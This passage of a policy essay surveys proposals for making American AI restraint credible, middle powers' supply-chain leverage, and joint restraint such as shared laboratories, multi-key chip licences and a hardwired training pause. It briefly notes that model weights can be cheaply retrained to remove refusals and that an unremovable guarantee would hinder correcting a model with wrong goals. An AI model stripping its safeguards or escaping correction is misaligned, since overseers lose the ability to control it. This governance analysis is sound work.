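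The government could make the clause harder to remove by adopting a public procedure for changing the specification, with audits and strict limits on who may use a model without the clause. An official who wanted to misuse the model would then have to break more rules and involve more people. The government could also pay researchers to make models follow their specifications more reliably. That research would be valuable, but funding it would be a weak signal because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

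Another option is to build limits into the hardware. Engineers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are mechanisms on AI chips that could stop a model from having particularly threatening capabilities. These mechanisms may take several years to develop. They also would not remove every threat, because a model that cannot design weapons may still make scientific discoveries that people can use to design them.

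Some of the weapons that would worry a rival most would probably fall under special access programmes, which protect the Pentagon's most sensitive technology. The defence secretary can waive normal reporting for some of these programmes, so that only a few senior members and staff of congressional committees learn about them. Patell and Guest suggest banning such waivers for weapons derived from AI and promising to use these weapons only in response to aggression. They also want the Pentagon's top policy official, who helps oversee the programmes, to take part in talks with other countries. New rules for AI-derived weapons could lead rivals to think the weapons are on the way, but Patell and Guest think the reassurance would probably be worth this risk.

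Congress could also take more control over the decision to attack. Presidents ordered air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 without prior approval from Congress. A law requiring presidents to consult Congress beforehand would give opponents of a first strike a chance to object, and would make it harder for a president to go ahead over their objections.

Such a law would have to be worded carefully to cover an AI-enabled attack. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A president could also order it as a covert action, and current law allows long delays in informing the full intelligence committees about those. Patell and Guest would tighten these rules, but earlier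 bills to reform war powers failed. A rival would also still have to believe that Congress would oppose an attack that promised an easy victory.

Appointments and diplomacy might help in smaller ways. The United States could choose military leaders who have shown respect for other countries' sovereignty, although their views might change once they had far more power. Private assurances are weak evidence because a government can easily give them without meaning them. Regular talks are still useful because a rival can check whether American aims are changing, and American officials can find out whether the rival believes their promises.

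### Chips as a forfeit

Patell and Guest's proposal to keep American AI chips in another jurisdiction is a reducible cost. They chose chips over money because the United States could wait for a ten-year deposit to be returned and then attack. Chips can stay abroad indefinitely because American companies can keep using them remotely. Alternatively, the third party could return a deposit some years after American AI reached an agreed level, giving rivals those years to catch up or negotiate a new arrangement.

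Nobody knows how large the forfeit would have to be. A deposit that would be painful to lose today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest mention increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing something that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. With chips, the share that remains at home also matters, because most AI chips are in the United States and losing a few data centres abroad would do little to restrain it. Moving enough chips to make a difference would give the host country great power over the American economy, and it could seize the chips without good cause.

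A state with overwhelming military power might also take its chips back from the host country by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike both countries at once. That would be harder than attacking one, but perhaps not hard enough to stop a state with a decisive strategic advantage.

Automatic degradation would impose the penalty without a host. One version is a switch that cuts the power to important military data centres if it detects an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar rule, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A rival might fake evidence of a first strike to disable American systems, and a false alarm could be disastrous. The United States could also build new systems without the switch.

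### Making an attack impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would remove the option of trampling, so how much a state could gain from it would no longer matter. AI developers could provide such a guarantee by ensuring that models lack the capabilities that might bring decisive military power, or by building models that have these capabilities but will not use them to trample another state, even if the government orders them to.

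Active shields would apply the same idea to weapons. Eric Drexler suggested in 1987 that advances in technology might allow weapons that work only for defence. A missile might fire only after its sensors confirmed an enemy attack. The United States already puts electronic locks on nuclear weapons, but these only stop individuals from firing them without permission and do not restrict the military as a whole.

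Active shields would have to make up much of the American arsenal, or the United States could attack with its other weapons. Their sensors would also have to resist deception by both sides. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. Patell and Guest think a simple geographical limit would be more reliable, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters the rival's airspace. It would only need to detect its own location. But such a missile could not retaliate either, so a country that relied on it would weaken its own deterrent.

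The rival would then have to verify the guarantee. One demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but to show that no American system can, inspectors would again have to rule out undeclared models. A single secret data centre could make the guarantee worthless.

On each visit, inspectors would need to confirm that nobody had altered a model since the last one, because anyone with its weights, the numbers it learns in training, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing requests. But the United States would want to keep many details secret so that its rivals could not learn how to build better models. Methods for checking a model without exposing them are still at an early stage.

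A safe model might also help build an unsafe successor. Developers could in theory train each generation to refuse to work on a successor that lacks the same guarantee. Patell and Guest warn that this would be technically very difficult and could be dangerous. A guarantee that nobody can remove would reduce developers' ability to correct a model that has the wrong goals, and someone could use the same technique to make malicious principles permanent.

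### How much reassurance a rival needs

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if a rival is sure that the United States wants to trample it and will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Technical breakthroughs and a great deal of political effort might still make restraint credible. They are more optimistic if the rival is uncertain, which they consider more realistic.

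Suppose, for example, that B will attack if it sees more than a 20% chance of being trampled by A. B thinks there is a 70% chance that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 70% chance that A will get one if it is, and a 60% chance that A would then trample B. The overall chance is about 29%, so B attacks. Measures that reduced the last figure from 60% to 40% would bring the overall chance just below 20%, and B would wait. If B were sure that A would get the advantage, the same measures would leave the overall chance at 40%, and B would still attack. Uncertainty also makes promises easier because, if B expects to catch up eventually, A's promise only has to last until then.

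A rival has good reasons to be uncertain whether AI will give anyone an overwhelming advantage. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that overcoming nuclear deterrence would be hard even for a superintelligence, partly because states can keep their nuclear command systems off outside networks. It adds that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI improves over months or years rather than days. China could use that time to negotiate or to prepare an attack. What governments believe matters more here than what is technically possible. American officials who describe AI as a race with one winner make it harder to persuade a rival that nobody will gain an overwhelming advantage.

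Some researchers use "restraint" for a much broader change in American policy. In *AI and Grand Strategy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen use the word to mean fewer military commitments abroad and more economic partnerships. They do not consider China's pursuit of AI an existential threat, because nuclear weapons already protect the United States. Their strategy might reassure China by reducing American military activity and punitive trade measures. But it includes no promise about how the United States would use overwhelming power, and it favours light regulation and more AI in the armed forces. China could see those policies as preparation for dominance.

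Two proposals from RAND rely less on promises and more on making an attack pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops. The strategy does not try to win the race to artificial general intelligence or to slow it down.

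Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) combines restraint with resilience. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States to avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone, so the United States would also keep investing in AI, watch Chinese progress closely, and protect its data centres and other infrastructure. If neither side could disable the other with a surprise attack, both would have less reason to try.

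Mazarr can rely on fairly weak promises because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment at which one country could dominate. Then the penalty for breaking a promise would not have to outweigh an almost unlimited gain. If he is wrong, some of his protective measures could make restraint harder to prove. He suggests dispersing and concealing parts of the American AI infrastructure, which would make a surprise attack more difficult but would also make it harder for China to confirm that the United States was not breaking its promise in a hidden data centre.

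## The case for becoming hard to replace in the supply chain

A middle power has no overwhelming AI advantage to give up, but it may make something that the leading powers need and cannot quickly get elsewhere. Supporters of embedding hope that this dependence will lead those powers to keep selling the country their best models and hesitate to threaten it. The country would not have to build its own frontier model or place much trust in the leading powers' intentions.

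### Unequal dependence

The economist Albert Hirschman worked out how trade gives one country influence over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Trade strengthens a country directly by supplying goods it needs, for example in a war. It also gives the country power over its partner, which would suffer if the trade stopped. That power depends on how much the partner gains from the trade, and on how long and painful adjusting to its loss would be. It also depends on the people in the partner country who live off the trade, since they will press their government to stay on good terms.

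When two countries trade, both gain, so both would lose if the trade stopped. The country that would lose less has influence over the other. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for 1 or 2% of Germany's. Germany could have replaced Bulgaria fairly easily, but Bulgaria had nowhere else to sell so much.

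The amount of trade can be a misleading measure of influence, though. A part that makes up a tiny share of a data centre's cost may delay the whole project if it is unavailable and only one supplier makes it. A small country that makes such a part can therefore hope to influence a much larger one.

### When a threat to stop supply is believable

In a hypothetical case, a middle power makes a component for AI chips, and the leading power that buys it has withdrawn the middle power's access to its frontier models. The middle power threatens to stop deliveries until access is restored.

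| | Monthly loss, $ billion | Months to find a replacement | Total loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, without the component | 10 | 18 | 180 |
| Supplier, without the sales | 2 | 12 | 24 |

Suppose restoring access would cost the buyer $30 billion, in security risks and in computing power its own companies could have used. The buyer would do better to give in than to lose $180 billion. If access is worth $60 billion to the supplier, stopping deliveries makes sense as long as there is more than a 40% chance that the buyer will give in, even if the supplier loses the full $24 billion either way. The buyer has good reason to give in, so the chance is probably higher than that and the threat is believable.

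The buyer can escape by shortening the time it would have to go without the component. At a loss of $10 billion a month, it would rather refuse if it could replace the component within three months. It can also shorten the gap without waiting for a new factory, since a 16-month stockpile would cover all but two of the 18 months and limit the loss to $20 billion.

Retaliation also changes the result. If the buyer withholds chips or cloud services during the stoppage, and this costs the supplier another $4 billion a month, the supplier would lose $96 billion over the full 18 months, which is more than access is worth. It could last ten months before its losses reached $60 billion. The buyer should still give in if it expects the supplier to hold out for more than three months, but it now has reason to doubt that the supplier will, especially if the supplier relies on it for defence.

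Carrying out a threat to restrict supply also weakens the next threat, because it gives the customer a reason to reduce its dependence. Japan had a strong position in chipmaking chemicals, but when it restricted exports to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*).

Brookings therefore advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their lithography, memory and materials to exert pressure. It would rather everyone understood that a break would hurt both sides, which gives Washington its own reason for restraint. It expects the United States to react even to a carefully presented joint effort, perhaps with licence conditions on advanced chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security ties. But a supplier that has ruled out ever stopping deliveries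 has little leverage left, so the approach works best if the United States remains slightly unsure what its suppliers would do.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, favours a much blunter approach. It argues that middle powers need a credible alternative to American AI, and that only China can provide one. In its view, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if Washington refuses them adequate access. In the example, selling to China would reduce the supplier's losses, and Chinese models would partly replace the American ones.

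Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments currently consider. The threat is also legally weak because American export rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. In a milder version, from Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, a group of middle powers would be ready to switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This would provoke Washington less, but open models are a good alternative only while they are close to the frontier.

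### Finding something to supply

Few countries already control a chokepoint. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) advises governments that want one to audit their supply chains and concentrate on one or two areas of existing strength. It calls this path "specialize" and describes three others: aligning with a superpower, sharing capabilities with other countries, and hedging between suppliers. Specialising is the most direct way to increase what a superpower would lose if ties broke down.

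Choosing an area is hard because a dominant position takes decades to build. TSMC has operated since 1987, and nobody knows which companies will matter as much in the 2030s. A country may also let its most promising company be sold too early. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which many people saw as a vote of confidence in British AI. Chatham House now regards the sale as a major strategic loss and wants governments to be able to block similar sales. But DeepMind might never have become a frontier developer without Google's money and chips, so blocking a sale could keep a company in domestic hands but leave it too small to matter.

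Leicht would look beyond the chip industry to things AI cannot easily provide, such as industrial data, robots and factories, because he expects progress to depend more on them as intelligence becomes cheap. He warns against relying on knowledge services, because AI may replace them or they could move to the United States or China at little cost.

He also thinks an ally's manufacturing could be very useful to a leading power in a close race. AI multiplies what an economy can already produce, so an ally's factories can help as much as a better model. If AI doubles the output of 100 American factories, for example, they produce as much as 200 did before. An ally with 50 factories and the same AI would add the output of another 100, which is as much as the United States would gain if its own AI tripled output instead of doubling it. Germany or Japan could therefore offer the United States an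 industrial base to help it compete with China's, in return for models and protection.

This gives an ally something to trade, but little to threaten with. American data centres would keep running without German machine tools, but they could not expand for long without memory chips. AI will also improve American and Chinese factories, which may leave middle powers without a niche. Leicht replies that comparative advantage, the tendency of countries to specialise in what they do relatively well, should leave room for others while the great powers concentrate on AI. That is a good reason to expect trade to continue, but not to expect that the leader will be unable to do without it.

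A domestic copy of the AI industry would be even less useful for bargaining. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that a leader with frontier AI has no interest in a second-best version, but may still want goods that complement its own AI. He also fears that governments would protect their copy with rules against foreign models. Companies forced to use weaker AI would then become less competitive abroad, and governments would have to protect them too.

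Japan has made a similar idea official policy. In 2020 its governing party proposed an economic security strategy with two aims: strategic autonomy, which means relying less on other countries for essentials, and strategic indispensability, which means increasing the number of areas in which other countries cannot do without Japan. The government adopted both aims in its 2022 National Security Strategy. The two can compete for money, since spending on a domestic substitute for American cloud services does not make other countries more dependent on Japan.

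Noetra, a Japanese project with investment from 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories, where Japan has engineering skill and production data that others would struggle to copy. But Brookings points out that the project's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Japan may become harder to replace in robotics and still need American permission to expand.

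A country could also supply trusted verification. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that the United States and China cannot reliably verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. This gives states with ties to both an opening to certify and audit systems, and the paper's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals with about $10 million in funding, also lists independent evaluation and neutral verification among the roles middle powers could play. A trusted certifier would be slow to replace, but it would have influence only if both great powers wanted an agreement that needed verifying.

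### Data centres in exchange for models

A country with no special technology may still have land, electricity and money. American developers are short of computing power to run their models for customers. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht suggested that middle powers build data centres to relieve this shortage and ask in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, on terms at least as good as those in the American commercial market. He calls this compute-for-access and considers it the best general option so far.

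The United Arab Emirates has the best-known deal of this sort. It became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme. Chatham House thinks the Emirates used its capital, energy and location to win substantial concessions, but Leicht thinks it could not ask for much, because it was already difficult to persuade Washington to let the chips leave the United States. A close ally that can buy chips more easily might get better terms.

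Such a deal could also give American companies a reason to defend their host countries. Forethought expects data centres abroad to strengthen AI companies in disputes with their own government, and it advises middle powers to become large customers and shareholders as well. Hirschman saw the same mechanism in ordinary trade, where the people who profit lobby to keep trade going.

However, a company cannot guarantee a host access to its model if the company's own government may forbid it. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* argues that whoever has legal authority over a model's owner has authority over the model, wherever it runs. A host that lost access could retaliate by shutting down the data centre, but computing power is largely interchangeable, so the developer could move its work elsewhere if it had spare capacity there. The host's leverage will therefore weaken if the shortage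 of computing power ends, which is a reason to settle the guarantee before the data centre opens.

Hosting data centres can also bring physical danger. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates during the US-Iran war that began in February 2026. A government that hosts a larger share of America's AI capacity may need American protection more than before, which would offset some of the influence it gained.

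### Aligning, hedging and writing better contracts

Alignment, in Chatham House's scheme, means committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for access, security and lower costs. It is quick and suits countries that face an acute military threat or have little technical capacity. The junior partner must accept the superpower's rules and loses access to the rival's technology. Chatham House advises the junior partner to get mutual obligations in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend the arrangement, and to keep enough experts at home to evaluate foreign systems and prepare an exit.

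Even a valuable supplier can end up subordinate this way. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how a great power might offer exclusive access to its AI in exchange for a country's resources or manufacturing capacity. If exclusivity meant that the supplier in the earlier example needed 36 months to find other customers, a stoppage would cost it $72 billion, more than the access was worth. Its threat to stop supplying would then be much less believable, even though its component would still be indispensable.

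Friendly relations don't offer much protection either. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* notes that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, despite their "special relationship".

Hedging reduces a country's own losses rather than increasing the superpower's. Japan buys American chips and cloud services, uses domestic companies such as SoftBank for telecommunications, and invests in Japanese-language models for government. Governments that hedge need systems that work with several suppliers, and staff who can combine American, European and perhaps Chinese technology. Chatham House thinks hedging suits countries such as Japan and Singapore, which can afford it. Using technology from the US, Europe and China may make all three suspicious, particularly in defence.

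How much a country should spend on hedging depends on what it is worried about. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* separates three dangers. First, a supplier may raise its prices or stop offering its best model, so the country needs to be able to switch to another supplier. Second, a supplier may ration access because it wants the computing power for its own training or customers. A country can reduce the effect by buying from data centres in several places and having some of its own. Third, a supplier may cut the country off entirely. Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work, with a weaker model from a dependable ally as a fallback. He suggests that European countries could share a developer such as France's Mistral for this purpose.

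Rationing and cut-offs are especially hard to deal with because nobody can stockpile AI services. A buyer can store memory chips for months, but a country that uses a model in someone else's data centre loses it immediately if access is cut off. In a dispute, the leading power may therefore have time to wait, while the country that supplies it does not. A fallback model is worth more to the supplier country than its quality alone would justify, because it gives that country time for its own leverage to take effect.

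### Pooling several weak positions

The technology investor Judith Dada has proposed that middle powers bargain together, as guywj recounts. The Netherlands would bring lithography, South Korea memory, Japan chipmaking equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. The United States might work around any one of these, but replacing several at once would take as long as replacing the hardest one. The group could also share the losses from any retaliation.

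The group would be hard to hold together, because Washington could offer any member a better deal for leaving. guywj points out that a joint frontier model has the same weakness. Pooled leverage has the advantage that the companies and factories already exist, so members would still have their industries if the group broke up.

Brookings proposes a more permanent arrangement called "modular sovereignty". Countries would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing infrastructure, and keep control of how they use the results. They would still buy American technology, but have alternatives at enough points that losing one supplier could not force them into political concessions. Members would get access to shared infrastructure and intellectual property in proportion to what they contributed. A supermajority would make major decisions, so that no single country could block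 them.

According to Brookings, the most promising market is AI for critical infrastructure, health care, transport and defence, where customers care about who controls the system. The coalition could not win on price, because China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. The coalition would also need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most likely European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Brookings hopes government purchasing will fill part of the gap. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, and binding orders would help companies raise money to build.

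Europe has organised such projects both well and badly. The aircraft maker Airbus had its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and customers with firm orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had a standards association and little capital, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. A coalition that only coordinated national programmes would probably fail as Gaia-X did.

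An independent coalition of allies could also conflict with American demands for loyalty. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a coalition of allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

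Liu, who works at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, wants countries to share leverage rather than accumulate it. In what she calls balanced interdependence, small groups develop products together and each member excels at a different part. She gives the example of photonics, which uses light to move data between advanced AI chips. France's Soitec specialises in substrates, Israel's Tower Semiconductor in wafers, and the American company Lumentum and Sweden's Sivers in lasers.

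If each country needs the others, none gains much by cutting another off. This works well among countries of similar strength, but it is less certain to restrain a superpower, which could lose a product and suffer far less than its partners. The United States is also one of the partners here, through Lumentum. Balanced interdependence could make middle powers more reliable suppliers to one another, but to gain much influence over American decisions, they would need to make something America lacks.

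### What the strategy is worth in different futures

The value of a chokepoint depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), sorts the possibilities by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and cheap ones, such as open-source models. Each can be high or low, which gives four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

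In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies use huge amounts of compute to build much better models, and they learn to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips and has both the ability and a motive to restrict its best systems, as it briefly did in June 2026. Allied governments might negotiate limited access, but the public would get very little. For some middle powers, the best strategy is to make the United States reluctant to cut them off, by holding a place in the supply chain or through some other form of interdependence.

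Whether access is worth bargaining over depends largely on the gap between cheap models and the best ones. If cheap models are nearly as good, a country can get most of the benefit without anyone's permission, and it gains more by adopting AI quickly in its companies and public services than by bargaining. Fast progress makes adoption more urgent, because competitors will be changing too. If the gap is large but progress is slow, access still matters, but governments have more time to negotiate it and to find other suppliers.

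Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that leverage at chokepoints is useful in almost every future, and most useful where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to gather information, keep their options open and hedge against the most dangerous outcomes. They also warn against waiting for certainty. Taiwan would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew how much they would matter for AI. The speed of progress and the size of the gap are not independent, since large amounts of compute may increase both. The world may also move from one scenario to another.

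Fast progress may weaken this conclusion, because a leader with much better AI may also learn to replace its suppliers much sooner. In the earlier example, the supplier's leverage disappears once the buyer can find a substitute within three months. AI might design a new component in that time, but somebody would still have to build the machines, equip a factory and get it to produce reliably. How long leverage lasts depends mostly on how much AI speeds up this physical work.

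Leicht and Forethought both advise middle powers to bargain early, because their terms will get worse as the leader pulls ahead. To make an early bargain last, Forethought considers an arrangement in which allies would keep supplying chips in return for frontier models, and would hold kill switches that let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. This resembles the forfeit that Patell and Guest propose, with the suppliers in the host country's role. It has the same drawback for Washington, which would have to give other governments the power to wreck its AI industry. If suppliers could ever win such a concession, it would be while American developers still needed them to expand.

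## The case for joint restraint and shared infrastructure

If allies held kill switches for American data centres, they could halt AI development in the United States, but China could continue. Supporters of joint restraint see the same weakness in every arrangement that binds only one side. They want rivals to limit their AI development jointly, under rules that make it hard for anyone to leave unnoticed.

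Companies have the same problem, since one that pauses alone cannot slow the others. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that they are also under financial pressure to keep going. The Information, a technology news site, estimates that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and the investors behind such deals are counting on companies to move fast.

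### Why racing teams take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a race to make the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

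A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Both choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point. The value of an extra win equals the safety level, which is the chance that the AI works. The cut also makes the team's AI one point more likely to cause a disaster, but this only matters if the team wins, which happens half the time. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as the safety level is above 50%. Both teams end up at 50% safety, with a 50% risk of disaster.

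With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time and has less to lose from a cut. Safety falls to 20% and the risk rises to 80%. Less hostility has the opposite effect, because winning matters less. If *e* is 0.5, two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability both choose complete safety. With *µ* = 1, the model's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
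|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the size of the leader's lead limits how much safety it chooses. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 20%, since at any higher level the runner-up would gain by cutting precautions and overtaking it. All the risks fall as *µ* rises, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions. If *µ* is high enough and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can even reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut precautions to get ahead.

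Inspection could let teams choose their safety levels together. The teams in the model choose separately, so the result about information may not count against joint restraint, even though joint restraint depends on inspectors finding out what rivals can do. In the two-team example, each team expects a payoff of 0.25 at 50% safety and would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions. A team that secretly cut its safety to about 82% would raise its own payoff to 0.54 and reduce the honest team's to 0.33. Because cheating gains only 0.04, a modest penalty would be enough to deter it if inspectors could detect the cut. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend merging teams and building trust, and they warn that secrecy about capabilities can hinder an agreement.

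The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all of them have at stake. If one laboratory adopts the pace that all would choose together, its rivals also slow down, but not all the way to that pace. A lone pause therefore does some good in this model, though less than a rule for everyone.

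### Laboratories that belong to several states

Competing AI developers could stop racing each other by merging their projects into a joint laboratory. People who propose this often use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. Each member state has one vote on CERN's governing council and pays according to its national income. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. The laboratory continued without Spain when it left in 1969, and Spain returned in 1983.

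An AI laboratory run this way would hold the chips and the model weights itself, and its council would decide what to train. A member that left would lose access to both but would take home experienced researchers, who could help it start its own project. The laboratory's benefits would be harder to share than CERN's, because if it published its weights, anyone, including states outside the agreement, could use or retrain its models. Members would probably get access through a controlled service instead.

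Intelsat, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, based members' votes on their investment, which was roughly proportional to their use of the satellites. Its strongest member, the American company Comsat, began with about 61% of the votes, but a permanent agreement in the 1970s capped any member's vote at 40%. Members could use the network and earn a return on their investment. They also promised to consult Intelsat before setting up separate international systems, which made it harder to leave without the others knowing.

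A leading AI power would find Intelsat's voting rules easier to accept than CERN's. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat during the Cold War and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. A joint AI laboratory could easily follow the same pattern, bringing allies together without including the main rival.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out frontier training runs in a public-private project. Under this proposal, states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would give many countries a strong reason to join, but China could refuse and rely on chips it makes itself.

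*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing infrastructure and pre-train models together, so that they could reach the frontier without matching others' scale. Members would gain more control over the AI they use, but the project would add another competitor to the race unless it also made an agreement with the two leaders.

### Compute that needs several signatures

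States could also leave the chips with their owners and share control over when the chips run. Each chip would contain a secure component that allowed large training runs only with a valid digital licence, which might expire every month. Cryptographers can divide the power to sign a licence so that, for example, at least three of five keyholders have to agree. The keyholders might be the United States, China and three other states.

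If one keyholder left, the other four could still approve licences. Chips in the departing state could no longer do large training runs once the chips' licences expired, unless that state could break the lock. If every licence needed all five signatures, any keyholder could stop everyone's training. That would protect the United States and China from each other, but it would also let any keyholder demand concessions for its signature.

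The owners would keep the income from their chips. States without chips would get influence but no direct share of the benefits, though the keyholders could negotiate a share, for example by signing licences only for developers that offer them access.

In Patell and Guest's proposal, one host country could seize or destroy American chips. With shared keys, no single state would have that power, and an expired licence, unlike a destroyed chip, could be restored after a false alarm. However, the owner has the chips in its own building and may have months to tamper with them. Older chips would also lack the lock, so shared keys could not control existing data centres without some other form of monitoring.

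### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause that would depend less on locks. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run finished models but restrict certain operations that training needs. Designers could also make chips that run only approved models, or build a model's weights into the chip itself.

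Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, say that a pause in AI development could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. People could keep using existing models. Governments would phase out older chips as production of new, inference-only chips grew. A state that later left the pause would keep its inference-only chips, but it would need a new supply of training chips before it could resume development at full speed.

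The plan relies on chokepoints in the supply chain. ASML's most advanced lithography machines travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and their mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. Only a few countries supply refined rare earths, and high-purity quartz comes from a handful of places. Governments that controlled these supplies could slow a country that refused to join. Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than persuading it to agree. The paper therefore studies only a pause that both the United States and China want, as long as each can check on the other.

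Existing chips would need monitoring until the new ones replaced them. Inspectors would first have to find nearly all of them, using records of manufacture, sales and tax deductions. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. To go well beyond that scale, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for something else, such as serving customers. Fithian adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI.

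However, tax records will not reveal a government's secret data centre, and tools for checking what a chip is doing are still under development. In the English version of their article in Mint, Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that a pause might fail without a thorough census of existing chips, and that governments would have to monitor chip factories strictly.

The new chips will also take time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible, within one to four years. It warns that developers could probably adapt some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. Engineers would have to design future chips to be bad at training, and states would have to trust that nobody could undo this.

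### What could make limits unworkable

The hardwired pause assumes that governments can find most of the chips and that training a frontier model takes a great many of them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how these conditions could disappear. He considers an agreement under which states ban training runs above a compute limit and move large groups of chips into monitored data centres.

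Smuggled chips may leave no records, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips in advance. Governments may also refuse to let rivals into military data centres, so even an honest government might be unable to prove that it is complying. If states stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that they are off, but they would lose the economic benefits of running existing models. Barnett expects new chips to be much easier to track than old ones, because so few factories make them.

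Better algorithms could do more lasting damage. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If Astra takes 100,000 chips, which is Fithian's figure, a threefold annual improvement would let a cheat match it with 10,000 chips after a little over two years, and with about two chips after ten. At the fastest rate, 10,000 chips would be enough in under seven months. The number would stay above 10,000 for a decade only if training became no more than about 26% more efficient each year.

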